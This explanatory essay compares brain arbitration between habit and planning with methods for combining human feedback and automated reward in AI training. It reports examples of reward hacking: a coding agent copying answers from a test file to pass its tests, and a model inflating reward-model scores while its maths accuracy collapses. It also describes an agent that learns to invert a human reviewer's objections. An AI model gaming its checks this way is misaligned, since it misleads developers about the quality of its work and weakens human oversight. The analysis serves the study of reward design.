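Habit and planning have the same target. Daw and colleagues write that "both controllers are pursuing identical rational ends", and in the model by Geerts and colleagues both systems estimate the same expected future reward. This holds even when a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Habit and planning give the lever different values, but both belong to one animal, and its present appetite determines which value is right.

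Reviewers and tests both assess whether a patch works, the tests by checking what the function returns for, say, ten inputs. But a reviewer may also consider whether someone can maintain the code next year, so the two are only partly judging the same thing.

The brain faces doubt about the target when it combines the senses, because a flash of light and a sound may come from one object or from two. Averaging their positions makes sense only if they come from one. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* points out that standard models of weighting assume a single cause, so they offer no principled account of what to do when the signals conflict.

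Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, tested how people handle this. Nineteen people saw a brief flash, heard a brief tone, or got both at once, and reported which of five positions each had come from. In the fitted model, the standard deviation was 2.1 degrees for sight and 9.2 for hearing, so inverse-variance weighting would give sight about 95% of the weight, close to the 16/17 in the example. If people always merged the two, they would hear almost every tone where they saw the flash.

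People heard the tone as closer to the flash than it was, but this effect was weaker the further apart the two were. Körding and colleagues explained this with a model that calculates how likely it is that both signals have a common cause, and merges them to that extent. A model in which people always merged the signals fitted the data far worse than both this model and one in which they never merged them.

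The same calculation could apply to reviewers and tests. Suppose they measure the same thing on 80% of tasks, where their scores differ only by noise with a variance of 4.25. On the other 20%, their targets also differ by a random amount with a variance of 25, so the gap between scores has a total variance of 29.25. If the gap is normally distributed in both cases, a gap of 2 points implies an 88% chance that they are measuring the same thing, and a gap of 6 points implies a 22% chance.

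This would be a useful warning, but the developer would still have to decide whether to reward a coding agent's patch when the reviewer and the tests are measuring different things. A person who concludes that the flash and the tone are separate can report a position for each, but the agent can submit only one patch.

People don't always detect a conflict, either. *A review of human sensory dynamics* cites an experiment in which more than half the participants merged the direction of movement they saw with the direction they felt, however much the two differed. The review also says that, in general, nobody can separate bias from noise in such signals without prior knowledge of the bias.

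### Events that correct the brain

The brain's controllers are often biased, but events tend to reveal the bias. Geerts and colleagues simulated an experiment in which rats swam to a hidden platform. After every four trials, the experimenters moved the platform and a landmark together, keeping the distance and direction between them fixed. On the first trial after a move, healthy rats lingered where the platform used to be, and rats with damage to the hippocampus, which supports mental maps, found the platform faster. In the model, the map is biased towards the old position, while the habit system learns where the platform is relative to the landmark. Over many sessions, the habit system's prediction errors shrink, and the arbiter gives that system more weight.

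The arbiter can do this because the platform is either there or not, regardless of what each system predicted. In the lottery with the adviser, the winning card provided the same independent check on both advice and experience.

This is also where the brain's arbitration improves on inverse-variance weighting. A source's average squared error against what really happened includes its bias as well as its variance. In the example with a bias of 3, that error is 9.25 for measured reward and 4 for human judgment. If the arbiter weights each source by the inverse of this error, measured reward gets

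(1 / 9.25) / (1 / 9.25 + 1 / 4) = 0.30

which is exactly the best weight from the table. The arbiter doesn't need to know that the tests are biased, or by how much. It only needs to see the true quality often enough to score both sources. The match is exact only when no more than one source is biased and the errors are independent, and the 2014 arbiter uses the absolute size of errors instead of their squares. Still, a rule based on prediction errors can handle bias that a rule based on scatter cannot.

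In training, that third signal is often missing. The developer scores the agent using reviewers and tests, and may have no later outcome to check them against. A developer could test how well a reward model predicts new human judgments, but its prediction errors only measure how closely it agrees with people. If the people share a bias, a reward model that has learned it will predict their judgments very well even when those judgments are wrong.

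Some software produces later outcomes, such as a patch crashing in use or a maintainer reverting it. But this evidence arrives slowly and covers only patches that somebody chose to use, so an arbiter would learn little from it about patches that the tests or reviewers had rejected.

The brain meets the other two conditions, independence and correct variances, less well. Habit and planning learn from the same rewards, so a run of good luck can mislead both. Daw and colleagues also suggest that a planner may search part of the way and use cached values for the rest, which would carry habit's mistakes into the plan. The brain's estimates of variance are probably rough too, since an arbiter based on recent errors can attribute randomness in the world to an inaccurate controller. Developers face both problems as well. Unlike the brain, they also lack a guarantee that the two sources share a target,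 and regular outcomes that score both.

### What developers could borrow

In *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning*, Lee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) argue that AI researchers should copy how the brain trades off accuracy, computation and time. Their argument is about agents that combine habit and planning, but parts of it also apply to agents that learn from reviewers and tests.

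One advantage of a running average of errors is that it takes little computation to maintain. An arbiter that used one could adjust to a test suite that changes every week, while a constant in a configuration file would stay the same until somebody noticed that it needed changing.

The weights could also depend on the kind of task. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people's reliance on planning varied with both the complexity and the predictability of the game. Similarly, a developer might find that tests predict later bug reports well for code that parses dates but badly for code that draws menus, so a single weight would be wrong for at least one of them. But setting separate weights requires enough outcomes for each kind of task.

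The brain also seems to weigh how much effort its more demanding controller takes. According to *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol*, people planned more when the rewards were larger, and less when they also had to keep learning how the task worked. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes a related theory by Shenhav, Cohen and colleagues, in which people exert mental control when they expect it to be worth the effort. Signs that the effort will be worthwhile include recent mistakes, surprising results, conflict between possible responses, and success the last time they tried.

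Human review costs a developer more than tests do, and how much it helps depends on the variance of the tests. Suppose both sources are unbiased and independent, and a review has a variance of 4. If the tests have a variance of 0.25, adding the review lowers the expected squared error by only 0.015. If the tests also have a variance of 4, it lowers the error by 2, over a hundred times as much. A developer with a limited budget should therefore send reviewers the patches on which the tests have high variance. But this calculation assumes the tests are unbiased, so a developer who followed it strictly would never review the patches that the tests scored precisely but wrongly.

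### Where the analogy misleads

Lee and colleagues' case is about how an agent should pursue a reward that someone has already defined. Deciding between reviewers and tests is part of defining the reward. If the brain's arbiter trusts the wrong controller, the animal gets less food than it could have, and the missing food produces prediction errors. When a training arbiter trusts the wrong signal, the agent collects plenty of reward, because the arbiter's mistake has changed what counts as reward. Nothing in the agent's own prediction errors reveals this. (Training also steers the agent towards whatever behaviour the biased signal overrates, so the bias may grow as training goes on.)

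The analogy is most likely to do harm by leading developers to treat a source's consistency as a measure of its reliability. Without later outcomes, a developer may use measures that are easy to calculate, such as how often reviewers agree with each other and whether tests return the same score twice. The reliability of habit and planning depends on how well they predict something outside themselves, which is much harder than being consistent.

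The analogy therefore helps mainly when the developer can score both sources against later outcomes. Weighting by recent error is then a good rule, and better than a fixed weight if the sources' accuracy changes. If either source can't be scored this way, the developer has to justify the weight by other means, however carefully the arbiter calculates it.

### Disagreements about facts and about what people want

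Suppose a reviewer thinks a patch returns the wrong date for 29 February, but the tests indicate that it doesn't. They disagree about a fact, which someone can check by running the function. Before anyone does, an arbiter with a record of how often each source was right about such facts has good reason to favour the more reliable one.

Now suppose everyone agrees that the patched code is easier to read than the old code and takes 5% longer to run. The reviewer prefers it, but the measured reward, which counts speed, is lower. Neither source is wrong, so it makes no sense to ask which is more reliable. There is no true quality θ to estimate until somebody decides how much speed matters compared with readability.

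Inverse-variance weighting still returns an answer when raters want different things, and that answer can look scientific. Suppose a company trains an assistant on ratings from two groups of users. Experienced programmers want explanations of about 100 words, and beginners want about 500. The company has 900 ratings from the programmers and 100 from the beginners, all equally noisy. The programmers' average is nine times as precise, so it gets 90% of the weight, and the assistant learns to write 140 words. If the company then collects another 800 ratings from beginners, the weights become equal and the target rises to 300 words, although nobody has changed their mind. The weights depend on how many ratings the company collected from each group, not on whose wishes should count for more. More data would make both averages more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together.

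What each group wants is a question of fact, and more ratings are a good way to answer it. Weighting by reliability can help estimate the programmers' and beginners' preferences separately. The company has to decide how to balance the two, though it could avoid the compromise by asking users how much detail they want.

It can be hard to tell which sort of disagreement has occurred. Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different model families, which they used as stand-ins for the true quality of answers. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so answers that one judge ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other. The judges may have valued different things in an open-ended answer, or one or both may have judged badly. The correlation fits either explanation, so building an arbiter to treat the disagreement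 as noise would mean assuming the second.

To decide whether to weight by reliability, a developer can ask what evidence would change a reviewer's mind. The maintainers in METR's study rejected some AI-written patches because they broke other code, and others because of their style. If a maintainer believes that a patch breaks something, a new test can show whether it does, and the result should affect how far the developer trusts both the maintainer and the old tests. No test result can settle an objection to style, so the developer has to decide whether the agent should follow the project's style and how much that matters relative to passing tests.

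## How have agents been trained on human judgment and measured reward together?

Researchers combined human judgment with measured reward in small games long before they did so for language models. A trainer watched the agent play and praised or criticised its moves, while the game kept score. The trainer was trying to help the agent score points, so both signals had the same target, and it made sense to ask how reliable the trainer was.

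### Trainers and game scores

Around 2010, Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining a trainer's feedback with the reward from a task. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) reports that two of them worked consistently well. Both influence which action the agent chooses without changing the reward. Action biasing adds the weighted feedback to the agent's value estimates when it picks an action, and control sharing follows the trainer's preferred action with a certain probability. Both methods use a separate weight, B, for each action in each state.

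B rises by a fixed amount whenever the trainer comments on that action in that state, and decays at every other step. It therefore measures how much feedback the trainer has given recently, regardless of its quality. A careless trainer who comments on every move gets more influence than a careful one who rarely comments.

Knox and Stone also tried lowering the human weight after every episode, which worked best in a simple game called Mountain Car. This assumes that the agent will outgrow its trainer, however good the trainer is. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, replaced that schedule with a weight that depends on the trainer's record. The agent first learns several policies, or rules for choosing actions, from the game's reward alone, and keeps the best few. It learns another policy from the human feedback. The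 weight on the feedback is then

w = Σ (performance × match) / Σ performance

Performance is how well each reward-based policy plays, and match is how often it chooses the same action as the feedback-based policy. If the three best Tetris policies clear 100, 80 and 20 lines, and agree with the feedback-based policy on 90%, 70% and 20% of moves, the weight is (90 + 56 + 4) / 200 = 0.75. When there is a lot of feedback, Sridharan suggests reversing the scheme, taking the feedback as correct and weighting the reward by how well it agrees with the feedback.

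Four people with little knowledge of the games trained the agents. In Tetris they gave feedback about twice per game, and the agents cleared significantly more lines than agents that learned from reward alone or used the shrinking weight. In a simulated football game where three players keep the ball from two others, the trainers deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, but combining feedback with reward still worked better than reward alone. It worked best when the agent spread each piece of feedback over the preceding moves, because people react too slowly to judge a single move.

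Four trainers is a small sample, but the bigger limitation is that trainers are given more weight when they agree with the policies that score best. That's reasonable in Tetris, where the goal is to clear lines. But a reviewer who objects to copying answers out of a test file would disagree with the best-scoring coding agents, so their judgment would count for less when it mattered most.

### A label as evidence about the best action

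Griffith and colleagues objected to converting feedback such as "that's right" into reward points. In their tests of older methods that did this, the best value for a word of praise was 100 points in one game and 1 point in another. Their method, Policy Shaping, treats feedback as evidence about whether the action was the best one available.

1. For each action in each state, the agent subtracts the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" labels. The result is Δ.
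2. It converts Δ into a probability that the action is best. C is the consistency of the feedback, the probability that a label is correct:

   P(best) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

3. Separately, it estimates from the game's reward how likely each action is to be best. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value, draws from all of them many times, and counts how often each action comes out on top.
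4. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Take C = 0.8 and Δ = 2. The feedback gives the action a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Suppose there are only two actions and experience gives this one 0.3. The products are 0.94 × 0.3 = 0.28 for this action and 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.04 for the other, so the combined probability is about 0.87. (With more than two actions, the labels on the others count too, because the method assumes that only one action can be best.)

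At C = 0.8, each extra "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is correct by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so two labels multiply them by 16. At C = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, and the agent ignores the trainer. At C = 0.2 it is 1/4, so the agent leans towards the opposite of what the trainer recommends.

Nobody has to choose a separate weight w. The trainer's influence grows with C and with the number of labels, and the influence of experience grows as the agent becomes surer of its values. If experience had given the action a 0.01 chance of being best, the same two labels would have raised it only to 0.14. The 2014 brain model averages its two inputs, so the combined value always lies between them, whereas multiplying can give a value outside that range. If experience had given the action 0.7 instead of 0.3, the result would have been 0.97, higher than either source alone.

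That extra confidence is justified only if the errors are independent. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors arise when it is communicated to the agent. Enough labels will overcome this kind of noise. But a trainer with a fixed misconception repeats the same mistake, and five mistaken approvals at C = 0.8 multiply the agent's odds that the wrong action is right by 1,024.

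### What happened when the labels were unreliable

Griffith and colleagues tested the method in very small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They replaced the human trainer with a program so that they could set how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right. They compared the method with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the reward. The table gives the results for Pac-Man over 300 games. An agent that learns without feedback scores 0, and the maximum is 1.

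| Simulated feedback | Policy Shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, always right | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| A tenth of moves, always right | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Half of moves, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Every move, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |

The last row matters most, because labels that are right 55% of the time contain very little information. With these labels, Policy Shaping scored almost the same as learning without feedback, while the other methods made performance clearly worse. In Frogger, the same labels made little difference to any method except control sharing, which scored −0.32.

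Policy Shaping had an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters told it the true value of C, the trainer's reliability. They had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. In a follow-up test of action biasing, making each label worth 1,000 points helped when labels were right 80% of the time. When labels were right 55% of the time, the same setting badly hurt performance in Pac-Man, and the best value was zero. So the older methods would also have done better if the experimenters had adjusted them to the trainer's reliability. The comparison is better evidence that knowing C helps than that multiplying probabilities does.

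C has one clear advantage over the older settings because it describes the trainer rather than the game. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 labelled states, Policy Shaping still helped without retuning. The other methods had almost no effect because the weight B faded before the agent had learned the larger game.

A developer would have to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues recommend overestimating C by as little as possible, though they warn that overestimating can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. Their advice also assumes that the trainer is right more often than not.

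### Estimating each trainer's reliability during training

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends Policy Shaping to several trainers of unknown reliability. The agent estimates each trainer's reliability, C, as it learns.

It does this by checking labels against its current belief about which action is best. Say a trainer has called an action right seven times and wrong three times, and the agent is 90% sure that the action is best. The seven approvals are then probably correct and the three objections probably mistaken, which gives

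C = (0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3) / 10 = 0.66

The agent uses this C to revise its belief about the action, uses the new belief to revise C, and repeats. It then adds the resulting estimate to a running average for that trainer across all the situations it encounters. The inverse-variance rule sets the size of each update, so an estimate based on many labels and well-learned values moves the average further. Finally, the agent multiplies its own probabilities by those from all the trainers.

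In a test on the same small Pac-Man game, eight simulated trainers had consistencies between 0.2 and 0.9. All eight estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one without feedback and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to do the opposite. Assuming C = 0.8 for a single trainer whose true consistency was very different severely hurt performance. For the trainer at 0.2, the agent multiplied the odds by four after each approval when it should have divided them by four.

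The estimates cannot be made from the labels alone, because the same labels could come from an honest trainer praising good moves or a dishonest one praising bad moves. The method uses the policy that the agent has learned from reward to tell the two apart. If the reward is wrong, it can therefore mistake an honest trainer for a dishonest one.

Apply it to the coding agent that copies answers out of the test file. Because copying passes every test, the agent is 90% sure that it's the best action. A reviewer has labelled it wrong nine times and right once, by accident. The first estimate of the reviewer's consistency is

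C = (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) / 10 = 0.18

and further passes take it to about 0.1. From then on, every time the reviewer objects to copying, the agent becomes more confident that copying is right. If the reviewer makes similar objections elsewhere, the running average falls as well, and the agent begins to invert the reviewer's advice on other matters.

Yamagata and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they note that a low estimate of C can mean either a bad trainer or a badly designed reward. They suggest that the people running the system investigate and change the reward if necessary. If the estimate is 0.18, investigating seems safer than having the agent do the opposite of what the reviewer asks.

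### Language models and the verifier's veto

Language-model developers often start with a verifier and add a reward model to cover its weaknesses, one of which is that it can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several verifiers on 750 answers to maths problems that are hard to check automatically. The strictest accepted only 10.1% of the correct answers and the best 68.4%, though both accepted very few wrong ones. A reward model with a low pass mark accepted 91.7% of the correct answers, but about a third of all the answers it accepted were wrong.

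The other weakness concerns GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. If the verifier accepts or rejects all of them, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that task.

Tao and colleagues' system, HERO, deals with both weaknesses by letting the reward model rank answers only within bands that the verifier sets. In each group of attempts, let p be the position of an answer's reward-model score between the lowest (0) and highest (1) among the answers with the same verdict. Then

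score = −α + 2αp if the verifier rejects the answer

score = 1 − β + 2βp if the verifier accepts it

With α and β at 0.05, rejected answers score between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers score between 0.95 and 1.05. The next table uses made-up scores to compare this scoring with a plain average of the two signals.

| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | Plain average | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
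| A | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.05 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The average ranks C first, even though the verifier rejected it. In HERO, C can rank above D but never above A or B. HERO has no weight w to set, because the reward model only ranks responses that received the same verdict from the verifier.

Tao and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 problems at a time. In each cell below, the first figure is the average score on tests with easily checked answers. The second is the average score on tests with hard-to-check answers, which another AI model compared with the known solution.

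| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4, 54.6 | 58.3, 57.1 | 62.0, 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1, 53.7 | 47.4, 54.2 | 56.8, 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1, 54.0 | 56.1, 58.9 | 58.8, 64.1 |

HERO has the best average in every row, and it also had the best average on a second, weaker base model. Its lead is smallest after training on problems that are hard to check, where supplementing a verifier matters most, and there it beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 and 2.8 points.

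Plain weighted sums of the verifier's and reward model's scores did much worse than HERO, which scored 62.0 on the easily checked tests and 73.2 on a set of 250 hard-to-check problems. Tao and colleagues tried giving the verifier 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight, and the best version scored 58.7 and 61.4. The verifier alone had scored 58.3 and 61.0, so adding the reward model this way gained only 0.4 points on each.

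This result seems to count against the kind of averaging that the brain models use, but the test may not have been fair. Reward-model scores can be far larger than a verifier's 0 or 1, and in one of Tao and colleagues' runs the mean score was above 40. If the sums used raw scores, a 90% weight would have given the verifier far less than 90% of the influence. A fairer test would put both signals on the same scale before combining them.

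The reward model did need to be constrained. When Tao and colleagues trained a language model on the reward model's scores alone, using problems that are hard to check, its average score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps. Over the same period, its accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% to nearly zero, because it had learned to raise its score without solving the problems.

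### When the veto is in the wrong hands

HERO's bands are only as reliable as the verifier's acceptances. In these maths tests, almost all of the verifiers' mistakes were rejections of correct answers, and HERO lets the reward model soften those mistakes. Tao and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system, and the results fit this explanation. Ranking only the rejected answers raised the score on hard-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4, and it mattered more than ranking the accepted ones.

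Tests of code can also accept bad patches. Patch A passed all ten tests by copying the answers. If a patch must pass every test to be verified, HERO scores patch A at 0.95 and patch B, the real repair, at −0.05. The reviewers scored them 0.3 and 0.9, but no weight on those scores can reverse the order. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, so letting test results override reviewers' scores would be much riskier in coding than in mathematics.

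HERO also doesn't test human judgment, because its reward model learned from maths answers whose correctness a program could check, not from people's ratings. The results show how to combine a coarse, precise signal with a finer, noisier one when both measure correctness. Reviewers who care about maintainability are judging something besides correctness, and using their judgments only to rank answers within a band may give them too small a role. Peng and colleagues' *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025), which Tao and colleagues mention, is closer to the coding agent's situation. It adds human preferences directly to checks of correctness.

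### Spread is not uncertainty

HERO has a second component, which makes some prompts count more than others. It measures how widely the reward model's scores vary across the attempts at one prompt, σ, and compares this with a running average, σ̄:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / [1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄))]

With weight limits of 0.5 and 2 and k set to 5, a prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.25, and one with a spread 0.4 above average gets 1.82. Tao and colleagues reason that prompts with varied scores offer more to learn from because the variation shows disagreement among the attempts. They say this variance reflects uncertainty, but it differs from the uncertainty that an arbiter needs.

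The spread of a reward model's scores across answers does not measure the uncertainty about each score. A reward model might score four answers to a prompt 1, 1, 9 and 9, and give the same scores if it were retrained on fresh data. The spread is then large, but the uncertainty about each score is close to zero. On another prompt it might score all four answers 5, when retraining could move any of those scores to 2 or 8. The spread is then zero, but the uncertainty is large. An arbiter that weighted by reliability would give the reward model more weight on the first prompt than on the second. HERO does something similar here, but only by coincidence, because it gives more weight to prompts with a larger spread. It would also give extra weight to a prompt where the reward model's scores were widely scattered at random. Measuring uncertainty about a single score requires another method, such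 as comparing scores from several reward models.

The prompt weight multiplies the whole score, so it scales the verifier's part and the reward model's part equally and also doesn't arbitrate between them. Adding it raised the score on the 250 hard-to-check problems from 69.4 to 73.2, but that is a gain of about ten problems and could be chance.

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and then divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.4 and 0.6 become −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0 and 1, so the division boosts prompts where the scores differ little. It would also cancel any weight that had multiplied all the scores for a prompt beforehand, so HERO's weighting can work only if training applies it after the division or leaves the division out.

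### Switching between the signals

Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) leave out the division in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* because they think it biases the balance between prompts. Their system, HARMO, trains models that answer questions about images. A rule scores the response when the question has a checkable answer, and a reward model scores it when the question is open-ended, so the two signals never score the same response. About three quarters of their 21,192 training questions were checkable.

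A switch avoids weighing a reviewer against a test on the same answer, which suits questions where only one of them is useful. It can't help with patches A and B, where both are useful. It also still needs weights between the different kinds of question. Without the division, if a rule's scores range over 1 point and a reward model's over 10, the open-ended questions will influence training up to ten times as strongly.

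Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 39.3 on three tests of visual mathematics. Training on the reward model alone raised the average to 42.3, and the switch raised it to 44.4. (Gulhane and Indurthi's main comparison lists 45.1 for the switch, but they report the same figure elsewhere for the switch plus a reward for correct formatting.) Scores on general and document-reading tests barely changed. The improvement was mostly in mathematics, where the rule does the scoring, so the experiment is evidence that replacing a reward model with a rule helps when a good rule exists. We learn little from it about how well the reward model handled the open-ended questions.

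Training can also use both signals at different times. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with four rewards. The first was correctness plus a small bonus for format. The second was a continuous score combining closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its wording, signs of step-by-step reasoning, and consistency. The other two were schedules that began with one of these rewards for 50 steps, shifted gradually to the other over the next 100, and finished on it.

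The model trained on plain correctness scored 40% on the test problems, compared with 33% for each of the two hybrid schedules and 28% for the continuous reward. Sahoo writes in the abstract that hybrids improve convergence speed and training stability over either pure reward. But by Sahoo's stability measure, the continuous reward was the most stable of the four, and one of the hybrid schedules was the least stable.

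The differences in accuracy are weak evidence too. Sahoo ran each condition once on 100 problems, so a gap of seven problems could easily be luck. The continuous score came from hand-made formulas and included no human judgment, and a model could raise it by writing "first" and "second" without reasoning any better. The experiment does illustrate that a richer signal can be worse than a plain one if the extra information is about the wrong thing. The schedules, like Knox and Stone's shrinking weight, depended only on the step number, so they would have shifted towards a bad signal as readily as a good one.

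*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to explain their chess moves, and used a program to check each kind of claim in the explanation against a chess engine. The weights follow a running average of the model's scores on each kind of claim, as in the brain models, but in the opposite direction, so the kinds with the lowest scores get the most weight, with a minimum for the rest. If a model averages 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three kinds of claim, the weights could be about 0.16, 0.30 and 0.54, depending on how strongly the developer makes them respond to the scores. For one 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was almost the same after training on the final move alone (53.4%) and after training with the checks (53.6%). But the best move named in the explanation matched the explanation's own evaluations 72% of the time without the checks and 98% with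 them.

Giving the most weight to the lowest scores makes sense when every check is known to be accurate, because a low score then means the model has something left to learn. With coding tests it could backfire, because weights based on the agent's scores rise for broken tests as well as hard ones. For example, a test that requires a misspelled error message would fail nearly every good patch, so its weight would rise until the agent learned the misspelling.

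### The brain's rule in artificial agents

Engineers have also built agents that use the brain's arbitration rule fairly directly. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) outlined a design in which reward and state prediction errors set the balance between habit and planning. The same group then gave the full equations and simulations in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026).

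In the simulations, four agents search a walled grid of 24 by 36 cells for a radio beacon. Each has a habit system that uses Q-learning and a planner that stores where each move led and replays those memories to update its own values. A third system pulls the agent towards doorways and away from areas without GPS, as a smell might attract or repel an animal.

The arbiter sorts each controller's prediction errors into near zero, negative and positive, and counts them. If n of a controller's N errors were near zero, its reliability is

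χ = n(N + 1) / (N − n)

and planning gets a weight of χ(planning) / [χ(planning) + χ(habit)]. Suppose that after 100 moves planning has been nearly right 90 times and habit 60 times. Their reliabilities are 909 and 151.5, so planning gets 86% of the weight. Weights in simple proportion to 90 and 60 would have given it 60%, so this version favours the better controller much more strongly.

As training went on, the agents came to rely more on planning. They did so less when the third system was active, because that system kept them out of areas where rewards were hard to predict, which made the habit system look more reliable. The habit system's learning rule was the same in both cases, but the agents went to different places and so were judged on different situations. The agents with all three systems settled on a good route fastest, after about 200 episodes.

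Shan and colleagues did not compare the arbiter with a fixed mixture of habit and planning, so the results don't show that adjusting the weights helped. The formulas also have two weaknesses that would matter more in a less predictable world. First, they count old predictions as much as recent ones. If planning had been nearly right 900 times in 1,000 and then failed 100 times in a row, while habit stayed right 60% of the time, planning would still get 75% of the weight. Second, the arbiter applies the same threshold to both kinds of error, although they are measured in different units. The planner's error is a distance divided by the largest distance on the grid, so an error of one cell is about 0.02. The habit system's error is in units of reward, where a doorway is worth 8 and the goal 100. Once the planner has tried a move, its error can hardly exceed the threshold unless the threshold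 is tiny, so part of the shift towards planning may come from the difference in units.

Neither navigation paper uses human feedback, and none of the feedback methods from Knox and Stone's to HERO applies the brain's rule to human judgment and measured reward. Yamagata and colleagues' method comes closest because it keeps a running estimate of each trainer's reliability. But it doesn't estimate the reliability of the reward, which it uses as the standard for judging the trainers. The navigation arbiter, by contrast, scores both habit and planning against where the agent ended up and what reward it received.

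## Can a training system tell how unreliable its feedback is?

An arbiter that weights sources by their past errors must later learn how good each patch was. Training rarely provides this information, so developers try to estimate unreliability from the feedback itself. They can ask one person the same question twice, ask several people, or train several reward models and compare the scores. These methods all measure inconsistency, so they can miss a source that is consistently wrong.

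### Asking the same person twice

In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), people chose what a robot should do in various scenes. Each participant answered the same 20 of the 1,800 scenarios twice, and the study gave more weight to those who answered more consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used repeated questions to filter its data rather than to weight participants. Participants had often failed to repeat their slight preferences, so the researchers tested models only on comparisons where people had called one answer much better. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out close comparisons, where reward models are most likely to go wrong.

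*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched two public datasets for near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. It argues that people who rate this inconsistently may have had no settled preference, rather than simply making a mistake. If so, collecting more ratings would average out the noise without getting any closer to a real opinion.

An older method estimates a trainer's consistency without repeating any question. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, assume that praise becomes less likely the further an action is from the one the trainer prefers:

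P(praise) = μ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here μ is the chance of praise for the preferred action, d is an action's distance from it, and σ is the trainer's tolerance. If μ is 0.9, an action one step away earns praise 55% of the time when σ is 1 and 85% when σ is 3. The system estimates σ and the preferred action together from past feedback. Forty people used it to train a virtual dog to catch rats. A small σ means that the feedback clearly favors one action, but σ is just as small if the trainer has the wrong action in mind.

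Asking a reviewer the same question repeatedly also fails to reveal consistent errors. A reviewer who always rewards tidy code without running it would give consistent answers, and could get more weight than one who runs the code but wavers.

### Asking several people

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows that raters can be consistent with themselves without agreeing closely with each other. People rated the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again, with the order reversed, no rating moved by more than one point. But different people agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.61 for similarity of form, 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. An arbiter would therefore classify nearly all of these raters as reliable if it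 measured consistency, but all of them as doubtful if it measured agreement.

Raters can disagree because some make careless mistakes, but also because they know or want different things. Suppose two of five reviewers run a patch and find that it gives wrong dates in leap years, while the other three only read it and approve. Their disagreement is a good reason to check the patch again. A rule that simply shrinks the reward wherever raters disagree would treat the two informed objections as noise. If nobody runs the patch, all five approve it and there is no disagreement, despite the bug.

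### Three ways to combine reward models

Comparing several reward models gives an estimate for every new answer without asking anyone. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning the scores of such a group, or ensemble, into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the mean score minus λ times the variance across models.

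In this made-up example, λ is 0.1.

| Answer | True quality | Scores from four models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.95 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 15 | 6 | 3 | 3.3 |
| C | 3 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When the scores are averaged, one faulty model is enough to rank B above A, and both cautious rules correct this. All three rules rank C first because the models all give it the same wrong score, so the variance is zero.

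The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean by ten and the variance by 100, so the same λ would penalize disagreement ten times as heavily relative to the mean. The cautious rules lower the reward for a doubtful answer, but unlike an arbiter, they don't shift weight to another source, such as the tests.

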